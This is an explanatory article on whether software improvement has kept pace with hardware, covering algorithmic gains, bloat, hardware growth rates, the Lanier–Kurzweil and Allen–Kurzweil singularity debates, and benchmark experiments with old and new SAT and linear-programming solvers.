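# Does Software Progress Keep Pace with Hardware? Algorithms, Bloat, Reliability and AI Forecasts

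## What it means for software to keep pace with hardware

Software progress is improvement in the programs that computers run, while hardware progress is growth in the computation that a machine performs per second or per dollar when the program stays the same. The two are hard for users to tell apart, because a result may arrive sooner thanks to a faster chip, a better algorithm, or a programmer who removed wasted work. Engineers have tracked hardware progress for half a century, and for much of that time it was regular enough to plan around. Software has no comparable record, and computer scientists have argued both that it improved faster than hardware and that it got worse.

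Whether software keeps pace matters to forecasters because more computing power helps only as far as software turns it into results. A machine a thousand times faster might run a thousand times as many simulations, extend a weather forecast by a few days, or open a word processor no faster than before. Many predictions of a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence would begin to change the world too fast for people to follow, projected the growth of computing power some decades ahead and assumed that software would follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defended that assumption, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked it.

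### Four kinds of software progress

People who disagree about whether software has improved are often talking about different properties of it. One is the algorithm, the method of calculation. Algorithms progress when a better method reaches the same result with less computation. For example, searching for a name in an alphabetical list of a million can take a million comparisons when reading from the top. Opening the list in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating takes about twenty on the same machine.

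Implementation efficiency is how close a program comes to the fastest way its hardware could carry out the chosen algorithm. The gap can be enormous. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course on software performance, Leiserson (2018) multiplied two 4,096 by 4,096 grids of numbers on a server with 18 processor cores. A few lines of Python, which an interpreter carries out statement by statement, took 21,042 seconds (nearly six hours). The same loops in C, which a compiler translates into machine instructions beforehand, took 1,156 seconds. Reordering the loops so that the program read numbers in the order they were stored in memory cut the time to 178 seconds, and the compiler's optimisation settings cut it to 55. Spreading the work over all 18 cores cut it to about 3 seconds. Working on small blocks that fit into the fast memory beside the processor,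 and using instructions that perform several multiplications at once, brought it down to 0.39 seconds.

That is a speedup of about 53,000 times on the same hardware, with every version doing the same 137 billion or so arithmetic operations. Leiserson warns students not to expect gains this large elsewhere, and matrix multiplication suits modern chips unusually well. The fastest version still reached only 42% of the machine's theoretical peak, compared with about 0.001% for the Python version.

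Reliability depends on how often a program crashes or returns a wrong answer, and on how much else fails when it does. Ease of development, or developer productivity, is how much working software people produce per unit of labour.

These properties often move in opposite directions because programmers trade one for another. Leiserson describes performance as a currency that programmers spend on correctness, clarity, portability and other things that usually matter more. The six-hour Python program is the easiest of the ten versions to write and read. A check that stops a program from reading outside its own memory makes it safer and slightly slower. A cleverer algorithm may avoid most of the computation but be so intricate that it takes months to get right. So programs may become slower over a decade in which many more people write many more of them, and whether that counts as progress depends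 on what the forecaster needs software for.

### An accounting of speed

Two of the four properties, the algorithm and the efficiency of its implementation, bear directly on how long a task takes:

time for a task = (work demanded × overhead) / (hardware speed × algorithmic gain)

Work demanded is the number of operations the task would take with a reference method, such as the best one from ten years ago. Algorithmic gain is the factor by which a newer method reduces that number. Hardware speed is operations per second. Overhead is the program's actual use of the machine divided by the use the task requires, so a program with an overhead of 1 wastes nothing. Poor implementation and software bloat both raise overhead. Bloat is memory, storage or processor time that a program uses but the user's task doesn't require.

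An invented example shows how the terms interact. Suppose hardware becomes 1.3 times faster each year, which makes it about 14 times faster after ten years. Suppose also that the task and the algorithm stay the same, while overhead grows by a factor of 1.25 a year as developers add layers of convenience, background services and code for cases this user never meets. After ten years the overhead has grown about ninefold, so the task runs only about 1.5 times faster, an improvement of 4% a year.

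Small changes in the assumptions matter a good deal because both rates compound. If overhead grew by a factor of 1.35 a year instead, the task would end up taking nearly 50% longer than it did at the start. Software would then be slowing down faster than hardware speeds up, as in Wirth's law, a saying that goes back to the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth.

The formula describes only a run that succeeds. If a program fails half the time and its user can see the failure and start again, the expected time doubles. More speed does not make up for a wrong answer that nobody notices. The formula also omits the months of labour before the first run. Its terms also affect one another. Developers let overhead grow partly because faster hardware hides it, and a program that uses one core of an 18-core server gets little of the hardware speed that its owner paid for.

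### How the size of the problem enters

The gain from a better algorithm can seldom be given as a single number, because it depends on how much data the program handles. Computer scientists describe this with asymptotic complexity, which is how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size n of its input, ignoring constant factors. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of alphabetizing file names, for which a simple method might take 0.5(n² + n) steps. When n is large, n² is much larger than n, so the convention is to keep only the n² and call the method quadratic, or O(n²).

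Better sorting methods take a number of steps proportional to n log n, where log n (to base 2) is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. For a thousand names, n² is a million and n log n is about ten thousand, so the better method saves a factor of about 100. For a million names, n² is a trillion and n log n is about twenty million, so it saves a factor of about 50,000. Hardware that improved by a factor of 1.3 each year would need about 18 years to match the first saving and about 41 to match the second.

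Complexity also determines how much more a user can do with a faster machine. With the 14-fold hardware gain of the earlier example, the quadratic method can sort a list only 3.7 times as long in the same running time. The n log n method, starting from a million names, can sort a list nearly 12 times as long. For some other problems, the number of steps in the best available method doubles with every item added, so the whole decade of hardware progress allows fewer than four more items. An extrapolation of computing power is therefore of very little use for predicting results unless the algorithm is specified.

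The constants that the notation drops sometimes matter. If each step of an n log n method took 50 times as long as a step of the quadratic one, the quadratic method would be faster on any list shorter than about 440 names. Sherry and Thompson cite a family of matrix multiplication methods, beginning with the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990, that are faster in theory but have constants so large that the two knew of no working implementation. They reconstructed full step counts wherever they could and found that such cases are the exception.

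Algorithms also improve less steadily than chips did. An algorithm may go thirty years without progress and then suddenly improve a thousandfold. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a 2020 article on where speed will come from once transistors stop shrinking, Leiserson and colleagues expect the gains from software, algorithms and hardware design to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". An average annual rate summarizes past algorithmic progress reasonably well, but a forecaster should be warier of extending it than of extending a hardware trend.

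### How fast hardware has improved

The best-known hardware trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, proposed a doubling every year, and he revised this to every two years a decade later. The revised version has held up well. In a table of processors from Aalto University, transistor counts rise from 3,000 in 1975 to 90 billion in 2023, or one doubling every 1.9 years.

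People often use "Moore's law" loosely for the growth of computing speed per dollar, and until about 2004 this did little harm. Smaller transistors switched faster and each drew less power, so a chip of a given area could run at a higher clock rate without overheating, a pattern engineers call Dennard scaling. Leiserson compares two Apple computers sold at similar prices: the Apple II of 1977, which ran at 1 megahertz and cost $1,395, and the Power Macintosh G5 of 2004, which ran at 1,800 megahertz and cost $1,499. Then the power savings ended. Thompson (2020) calculated that if the clock trend of 1985 to 2002 had continued, a chip in 2018 would have run at about 270 gigahertz, whereas the real one had six cores at 4 gigahertz.

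The usual measure of speed itself, as opposed to transistor count or clock rate, is SPECint, a suite of ordinary programs, including a compiler, that testers time on each new machine. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019), a chapter of the standard textbook on computer architecture, divides the growth in performance into periods. Performance grew about 22% a year before the mid-1980s. From 1986 to 2003 it grew about 52% a year, thanks to new processor designs as well as better transistors, and by the end machines were some 25 times faster than they would have been at the earlier rate. Growth then fell to 23% a year until 2011, to less than 12% until 2015, and after that to 3.5%, which doubles speed every 20 years.

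Manufacturers responded to the slowdown by putting more cores on each chip, which helps only programs whose work can be divided into parts that run at the same time. If a twentieth of the work must happen in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than 20 times faster, a limit called Amdahl's law. This limit constrains AI much less, because training and running a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplication, and AI chips are built around that operation. These chips have improved far more quickly. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, estimated that a dollar bought about 30% more performance each year. A newer estimate from Epoch AI, the research institute that also published Rahman's, is that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36%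 to 66%.

Twelve quarters are a weak basis for a ten-year projection, and growth within them was uneven. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. But a longer comparison on the same measure agrees with the average. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 from 2016, which also works out to about 49% a year.

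### Why the choice of baseline matters

Whether software has kept pace with hardware depends on which of these rates we use for hardware. The table applies five of them to the hypothetical task from earlier, again assuming that overhead grows by a factor of 1.25 each year. One rate comes from Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), which analyzes SPECint results through 2025.

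| Hardware baseline | Growth per year | Hardware gain in ten years | The task after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single processors since 2015 (Hennessy and Patterson) | 3.5% | 1.4× | 6.6 times slower |
| Average desktop systems since 2017 (Shape of Code) | 10.5% | 2.7× | 3.4 times slower |
| AI chips per dollar (Rahman) | 30% | 14× | 1.5 times faster |
| AI chips per dollar, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 54× | 5.8 times faster |
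| Single processors, 1986–2003 (Hennessy and Patterson) | 52% | 66× | 7.1 times faster |

The table is a sensitivity test, not a prediction, because nobody would tolerate the outcome in the first row for long. It shows how two people with the same views about software could reach opposite conclusions.

Estimates of annual performance growth differ even when they all use SPEC's integer tests. For the late 1990s, Hennessy and Patterson's series gives 52% a year. *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth* (2004), a report from Chalmers University of Technology, puts it at 41% from 1996 to 2004, and Shape of Code at about 26%. Part of the gap is probably because the textbook series takes the highest score of each year, as Hennessy (2020) labels it in his slides, while Shape of Code fits a trend through systems in general. The recent figures also differ because Hennessy and Patterson had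 too few results from the 2017 version of the suite to plot, so their much-quoted 3.5% covers only a few years. The 10.5% from Shape of Code is the better guide to ordinary computers today.

Estimates of hardware progress also depend on which kind of speed is measured. Hennessy and Patterson compare bandwidth, the amount of data a component moves per second, with latency, the delay before a single operation completes. Over 25 to 40 years, bandwidth in processors, memory, networks and disks improved by a factor of 400 to 32,000, while latency improved by a factor of only 8 to 91. Hardware progress has therefore helped programs that stream through large files much more than programs that mostly wait for one small item after another.

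Measured progress in AI chips depends on the number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, which keeps old and new chips comparable but misses the speed that newer ones gain from shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI's 49% figure weights each format by its length and uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real workloads may not approach. Performance also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) took these into account and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing capacity.

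Both of those figures describe the total stock of chips, which grows with spending as well as with engineering. The computation used to train the leading language models also depends on both, and it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). Better value per chip, at 1.3 to 1.5 times a year, explains only a small part of that growth. Most of the rest comes from higher spending, and budgets can stop growing for reasons unrelated to technology.

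The price of a finished result is the baseline most likely to mislead, and also the most tempting, because customers notice it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If chips improved by a factor of 1.5, the remaining factor of 3 to 7 came from better models, more efficient code, and economic forces such as competition between suppliers. A forecaster who treats the whole fall as the hardware trend and then adds an allowance for better software counts the software twice.

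## The argument over software in singularity forecasts

When the best-known dispute about software and the singularity began, processor performance was still growing about 52% a year, and both sides were willing to suppose that such growth would last for decades. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs that he attributed to many of his colleagues in computing. One was that Moore's law would improve the quality of information systems along with their speed and size. Another was that computers would soon, perhaps around 2020, become intelligent enough to transform or replace human life. The second belief depends on the first, because before computers can design ever better successors, someone has to write software capable of starting that process, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could.

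Kurzweil was one of his main targets. *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001) replied the following July and corrected the dates. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain by 2020, the software to follow around 2030, and machine intelligence to dominate biological intelligence by perhaps 2040 or 2050. He agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. The two men disagreed about whether Kurzweil had good grounds for expecting the software only about ten years after the hardware.

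### Why a faster laptop took all night

Lanier claimed that software follows a "reverse Moore's Law": as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, programs become slower and more bloated until they use up whatever is available. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and people were learning to run larger databases and networks. But he thought the basic techniques for making software had fallen far behind hardware.

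His main example was a program that indexed the contents of his files in advance so he could search them quickly. On a laptop he owned around 1990, indexing took about an hour. By 2000 he had a laptop that was faster and had more capacity, but he had to leave the program running overnight.

Part of his explanation was mathematical. Many algorithms take more than twice as long when the data double, and the engineering that speeds up processors also enlarges disks, so the data grow along with the speed. At the rate Lanier assumed, a doubling every year and a half, both would grow about a hundredfold in ten years. A quadratic method would then take about 100 times as long, despite the faster machine, while an n log n method that started with a million items would take only about a third longer. Lanier was right that few essential algorithms are strictly linear, but some of the most heavily used,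 such as those for sorting, are close enough that the problem hardly affects them.

Indexing is also close to linear, since the program reads each file once. Lanier's other explanation fits better. Different parts of a computer improve at different rates, and the capacity of his disks had grown faster than the speed of the connection to them. If an indexing program spends most of its time waiting for the disk, its running time is the disk's capacity divided by its transfer speed, and a faster processor barely helps. The job would go from one hour to eight if capacity grew eight times as much as transfer speed.

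This makes the laptop a poor example of software getting worse. The program had more work to do because the new machine held far more files, but the program's overhead may not have changed. If Lanier had copied only his old files to the new laptop, the same program would probably have finished in well under an hour.

Kurzweil gave much the same answer to another of Lanier's complaints, that computers responded more slowly to a keypress than they had fifteen years before. He invited Lanier to try doing a day's work to current standards on a fifteen-year-old personal computer. He argued that delays persisted mainly because users kept asking for more functions, and that faster hardware would otherwise soon have eliminated the waiting. This argument fits the files on Lanier's disk, which somebody had wanted to keep, better than it fits the keypress, because a person typing a letter has asked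 for nothing new. Neither man measured how much of the extra processing served functions that users wanted, so the slow keypress is consistent with both views.

Kurzweil answered the mathematical point by appealing to the brain. Its connections operate at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet it recognizes faces and speech in real time, so efficient methods for such tasks must exist. This is a good reason to think the problems can be solved, but it doesn't indicate when, and it has no bearing on databases or word processors.

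### Brittleness and old code

Lanier attributes most of the trouble with software to brittleness. A small error or change can make a whole program fail, whereas a living creature or a wooden bridge would only work a little worse. As a program grows, more of it consists of legacy code written for other circumstances, and programmers spend much of their time on small incompatibilities between the pieces.

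Lanier also blamed deadlines. Making life easier for future programmers takes time and money, so each programmer chooses shortcuts that leave the code more brittle. Moore's law adds to the pressure, because companies rush out new versions to exploit each faster processor. If he was right, hardware progress was one cause of bad software, and faster hardware would not help.

Lanier's *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound, 2006) describes a further consequence, lock-in. Once newer programs depend on an older one, changing the older one becomes much more expensive. Lanier (2001), in *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, gave the computer file as an example. Until the early 1980s, some computer scientists thought files were a bad idea and wanted one large distributed database instead. The first version of the Macintosh, which was never released, had no files. But Unix, which had files, spread from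 universities into business, and the Macintosh that Apple sold and Microsoft's systems had them too. By 2001, lecturers no longer presented the file to students as an invention.

Lanier concluded that it is "essentially impossible" to make computers do complex things reliably, in a way that people can still modify, without crashes or security breaches. He thought programmers could only approximate this, at great expense. If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, he expected a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone alive would be busy maintaining computers.

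Kurzweil pointed to software that rarely fails, such as the programs that land aircraft or monitor intensive-care patients, and said he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. On lock-in, he asked why the Internet had kept expanding despite its enormous infrastructure.

Both replies are true, but they miss part of Lanier's claim, which was that people cannot have software that is both reliable and easy to change, except at great cost. He did not deny that reliable software exists. Landing software is dependable partly because its makers test it at length and change it cautiously. Lanier, who had worked on medical simulations, reported that the first surgical one took 18 years and 5,000 patients to reach the point where doctors could test its usefulness. The Internet grew as people added machines and pages on top of basic rules for sending data that hardly changed, as one would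 expect from lock-in.

The 2001 essay also contains a better version of Lanier's thesis. Lanier wrote that what matters is how complicated a thing's interface to its surroundings is, and that only things with simple interfaces can follow something like Moore's law. A memory chip only has to store and return bits, while a word processor has to suit its users, their printers, their old documents and their other programs. On this view, a program that takes in equations and returns numbers could improve as fast as hardware, because its interface is almost as simple as a chip's.

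### What Kurzweil conceded

Kurzweil argued that software was improving, starting with the example of speech recognition. In 1985, he wrote, a $5,000 package recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training, made many mistakes and required the speaker to pause between words. In 2001, a $50 package recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training, handled continuous speech and was far more accurate.

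Customers were clearly getting much more for their money. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from software, because recognizing continuous speech with a large vocabulary takes memory and processing power that few people could afford in 1985. Price is also a weak measure of technical progress. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so a company with a hundred times as many customers can charge each of them far less. Lanier had also already acknowledged that speech recognition was better.

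Kurzweil's evidence on developer productivity is more revealing. From forty years of writing software, he estimated that productivity doubled about every six years, while the processing power a dollar bought doubled about every year. He said that three or four people in his company could do in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more people a year or more 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means four, the work took about a tenth of the labour, so productivity doubled every seven or eight years, which roughly agrees with his estimate. Both the estimate and the comparison are his impressions, but he had no motive to understate software's progress.

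Kurzweil stressed that both rates were exponential, but his own numbers supported Lanier on the narrow question of whether the writing of software was keeping pace with hardware. Over thirty years, five doublings multiply productivity by 32, while thirty doublings multiply computing power by about a billion. A doubling every year was optimistic even for hardware. Epoch AI's recent figure for AI chips is 49% a year, or a doubling about every 21 months, but that rate would still multiply computing power by about 160,000 over thirty years.

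*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a review by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, notes that Kurzweil's 2005 book argued that software would develop fast but did not compare its rate of progress with that of hardware. His forecast could hold despite slower progress in software only if programmers did not have to write the intelligence line by line, and he had a plan for avoiding that.

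### People or programs

Lanier thought that if there was anything to the singularity, the most important question was whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because of the nature of software itself. If people are the problem, a sufficiently intelligent machine could write better programs than they do and go on to improve itself, but if the difficulty is intrinsic, the machine would face it too. Lanier suspected that some of the bad habits he described, such as neglecting future maintenance, would persist even if "non-human agents" wrote the code.

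Lanier used an analogy with evolution to argue that the difficulty might be intrinsic, though he called the support it gave metaphorical. He compared programs to species, and evolution has never produced new species quickly. Bacteria can quickly become resistant to an antibiotic, but they would still take a very long time to evolve into owls. Lanier saw the same pattern in computers. In every example he knew, a layer that could change fast could not change much. Operating systems change slowly, while the applications that run on them change quickly. A programmer could write a new Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page, in very little time, but it would look much like all the other applets.

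He aimed this at colleagues who hoped to find one fast-changing layer and rely on Moore's law for the rest. He imagined them thinking that someone might run a neural network on Linux and wait for it to grow so large and fast that it had an insight and rewrote its own operating system.

Kurzweil replied that evolution speeds up because each stage provides better methods for producing the next. The first steps of life took billions of years, the main animal body plans tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web only a few. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, had already asked whether Kurzweil chose points that fitted the curve he wanted. A pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions to argue that space exploration was ending. Kurzweil had a good answer for computers, which was that adding more machines to the graph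 made the trend clearer. That answer works because every machine has a price and a speed. Body plans and the Web have no such common measure, so Lanier's objection still applies to the evolutionary timeline. Even if evolution does speed up, that would not refute Lanier's claim about layers.

Kurzweil's other reply was much stronger. In his own field, pattern recognition, engineers used what he called self-organizing methods instead of writing out every rule. These methods include neural networks, which adjust their internal numbers in response to examples. Such systems can behave in complex ways that their designers did not predict, without the brittleness of explicit logic, in which a programmer has to keep thousands of rules consistent.

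He cited the brain as evidence that this could achieve a great deal. He estimated that the human genome, without its repetition, contains only about 23 million bytes of information, less than Microsoft Word at the time, yet it gives rise to a brain with 100 trillion connections. The genome specifies a process with a good deal of randomness in it, and experience then shapes the connections.

Kurzweil's plan for human-level software was to study the brain's several hundred regions and reproduce their methods. He called thirty years a conservative estimate for modelling all of them in detail. As a sign of progress he cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing and used the models to pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil did not claim this was the only route, but he called it the most important part of his case, and critics later concentrated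 on it.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves reopened the argument in October 2011 with *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay in *Technology Review*. In the passages that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces, they accept that computing power may keep growing but deny that running today's software faster would be enough. They write that smarter software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and that scientists had barely begun to acquire it.

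They did not expect that understanding to grow exponentially. In an extract in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe scientific progress as irregular, with occasional flashes of insight amid slow laboratory work. They also argue that the further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an obstacle they call the complexity brake. They considered the brain an extreme case. *Week 6*, a post on a Harvard course blog, quotes them as saying that evolution has refined every neural circuit individually, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors.

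AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) reconstructs Allen and Greaves's argument, which considers three routes to human-level software by 2045: understanding the brain, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the first was too slow and that duplication would fail without knowledge of how the parts behave, however good the scans. They expected the complexity brake to slow the third route as well, since AI research showed no sign of exponential progress. AI Impacts objects that these claims are all qualitative. Even if progress is slow and there is far to go, one can't tell whether human-level software will arrive by a given date without some measure of the speed and the distance.

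Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, which he had written partly to answer critics who thought software was "stuck in the mud". His specific replies, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* also quotes, begin with the charge that his trends are not physical laws. He answered that thermodynamics predicts the behaviour of a gas even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule, and that many unpredictable projects can likewise add up to a steady trend. This comparison makes his forecast seem better supported than it is. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the random motion of its molecules, but Kurzweil had no similar derivation for technology, only a record of past price-performance.

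He answered the claim that every circuit is unique by repeating his argument that the genome is too short to specify trillions of separate designs, so the brain must contain a great deal of repetition. That counts against the most extreme picture of the brain's complexity, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long the work will take, because scientists can have a genome's full sequence and still not know how it produces a brain.

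Both sides were arguing mainly about neuroscience. Cannon (2011), who belonged to neither, raised the objection that has held up best. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, published within days, replied that the singularity does not depend on understanding, because people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon had brain scanning in mind, as Kurzweil did. But Kurzweil had also remarked in passing that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions, and this remark turned out to be a better guide to the next fifteen years than his plan.

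### Vinge's failed singularity

Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who helped popularize the idea of a singularity, took the software problem more seriously than Kurzweil did. In the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future, but he thought that if it didn't happen, a plausible reason would be that people never learned to "do the software".

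In Vinge's scenario, companies attempt ever larger projects to exploit more powerful hardware, and the projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Attempts at full automation fail worst of all. Human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once. Buyers then see no reason to pay for more advanced hardware that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law ends before reaching any physical limit. Simple, regular components such as data storage are the last to stagnate, which leaves the world with superb entertainment and huge databases but no software to make proper use of them. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

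In Vinge's scenario, hardware progress depends on software, because someone has to want the next chip enough to pay for its development. Lanier and Kurzweil had both left out this dependence. They treated hardware progress as given and asked whether software would follow.

In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, an earlier set of slides for a conference of systems programmers, Vinge (2005) half-jokingly proposed that the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows with the logarithm of the speed, bandwidth and memory of its hardware. Each doubling of hardware then adds the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in what people can do with it. This view is more pessimistic than Kurzweil's but less so than Lanier's, since under Vinge's law software never gets worse.

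Progress in ordinary processors began to slow in the mid-2000s because shrinking transistors no longer brought the power savings it once had. The slowdown superficially resembled Vinge's scenario, but people still wanted faster machines. For AI chips, the loop Vinge described has run in the opposite direction. Developers found software that could use almost any amount of computation, and buyers of that software now pay for the next generation of hardware.

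### What learned systems changed

Machine translation was an early example of that kind of software. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, described how researchers stopped asking bilingual experts to write rules for turning Russian into English and instead built models from many translated sentences. Such a model might assign a 0.6 probability to translating a Russian word as a particular English one, then choose the English sentence with the highest total probability. The models were too simple to capture all the nuances of language, but they did far better than the rules.

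Neural networks later extended the same approach to speech, images and text. The large language models behind today's AI systems are neural networks trained mostly to predict the next piece of a text. Kurzweil was right on the most important point, that developers would not have to write out the logic of language by hand. Lanier's picture of programmers struggling with ever more incompatible rules does not describe how these systems acquired their abilities. Allen and Greaves had observed that a medical program with immense knowledge of the human body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. Language models routinely make such inferences, and developers did not need a theory of cognition to build them.

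Kurzweil was wrong about how AI software would be developed. Neural networks took some early inspiration from neurons, but engineers did not build the leading models from detailed accounts of several hundred brain regions. Genetic algorithms, another method he listed, did not become the basis of these models either. Lanier had been sceptical of them, noting that a decade of attempts to evolve programs had done nothing for software in general. He had also qualified his conclusion, writing that he saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Better network designs and training methods were such achievements, though they would have been of little use on the computers of 2000.

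Lanier's claim about layers holds up less well. Training can enormously change what a neural network does while the operating system beneath it stays the same, so the network is a layer that changes both fast and far. The network on Linux that his colleagues imagined no longer sounds absurd, though such networks have not needed to rewrite Linux to be useful. The slow layers still exist, however. AI models write software largely in languages and on systems that people designed decades ago, and they save their work in files.

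The complexity brake also still applies, but to explaining AI systems rather than building them. Developers can build a large neural network without being able to explain fully how it arrives at an answer, although Allen and Greaves expected that lack of understanding to prevent such systems. Lanier complained in 2000 that AI was turning into a craft whose practitioners had stopped caring how their creations worked. Many of today's researchers care a great deal and are still trying to understand how these networks work.

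Vinge came closest of anyone in this dispute to describing this kind of software. In the same 2005 slides, he suggested that programming might become "an exercise in training/teaching" as the singularity approached, and that hardware was perhaps at last powerful enough for neural networks. He predicted that such programs would be far more wasteful than those of the most wasteful programmers of 2005, and that the source of the waste would be hard to find. A language model may perform billions of operations to add two numbers, which a processor can do in one, but nobody can go through the network and delete the unnecessary operations as a programmer might with a badly written loop. Vinge also asked whether anyone should trust such software with people's lives. When a trained model meets something unexpected, it seldom crashes and is more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. This avoids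 the brittleness that Lanier complained about, but the failure can be harder for users to notice.

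## Old and new solvers compared on old and new machines

Kurzweil's speech-recognition example combined the effects of better programs and better computers. Researchers can separate these effects by running an old program on a new machine, to see what hardware progress achieves alone, and a new program on an old machine, to see what software progress achieves alone. If they also run the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one, they can see whether one kind of progress makes the other more valuable.

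### Twenty years of SAT solvers

One such experiment used SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Engineers use them to look for errors in chip designs, among other things. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, too many to try one by one when n is large. Solvers of the early 1990s guessed the value of a variable, worked out what followed, and went back to change the guess when they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s researchers added clause learning. After a contradiction, the solver works out which combination of guesses caused it and records a rule against that combination, so it doesn't repeat the mistake elsewhere in the search.

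Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on two computers, a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. Finding the old programs was a large part of the work, and the researchers compared it to "digging through a burnt library". One solver's author had retired and its source code seemed to be lost, while another program would not run on any recent version of Linux.

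| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of these three | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of these three | | 124 | 198 |

On average, the new solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80. This modest advantage for software disappears if a user can pick the best solver for each problem, because each combination then solves 124. Fichte and his co-authors concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

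The old solvers solved an average of 53 problems on the old machine. Switching only the machine added 27 and switching only the solvers added 41, but switching both added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Twenty years of hardware progress increased the number of problems solved from 73 to 76 for Grasp, an old solver, and from 77 to 195 for MapleSat, a new one.

A likely reason is that the time a solver needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If Grasp couldn't solve a problem in 900 seconds, it would usually have needed far longer, so a machine some tens of times faster made no difference. With newer methods, many more problems came close enough to being solved in 900 seconds that a faster machine could finish them. Similarly, AI researchers have found that the advantage of some training methods grows with the computation available.

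A solver's age doesn't fully explain how much it gained from the new machine, though. Siege, from 2003, gained proportionally as much as MapleSat did. MapleSat had won a 2019 competition but was the weakest of the three new solvers on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Some apparent software progress may therefore exist only on the machines that developers wrote for.

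Whether hardware or software matters more also depends on which solvers are compared. The experiment included solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to represent different periods. His solver without clause learning, run after a program that simplifies the formula, solved 45 problems on the new machine. His clause-learning solver solved 31 on the old one, so hardware mattered more in that pairing.

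The choice of problems matters even more. Fichte and his co-authors rejected many recent competition problems as too large for the 1999 computer, so the old solvers weren't tested on the cases where they would have done worst. *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) removed that restriction by running solvers from three decades on the same modern hardware. On 300 problems from the 2011 competition, the best solver solved 249 and Chaff, from 2001, solved 103. On 400 problems from 2022, the best solved 284, Chaff 47 and Grasp only 7. Old solvers look worse on newer problems because people submit problems that are hard for the solvers of the day.

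### Forty-three million times faster

The best-known figure for algorithmic progress comes from linear programming. A linear program is a planning problem in which the cost and every constraint are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. One example is finding the cheapest production schedule that meets all orders. *Designing a Digital Future*, published in December 2010 by a council of advisers to the US president, gives an example from Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

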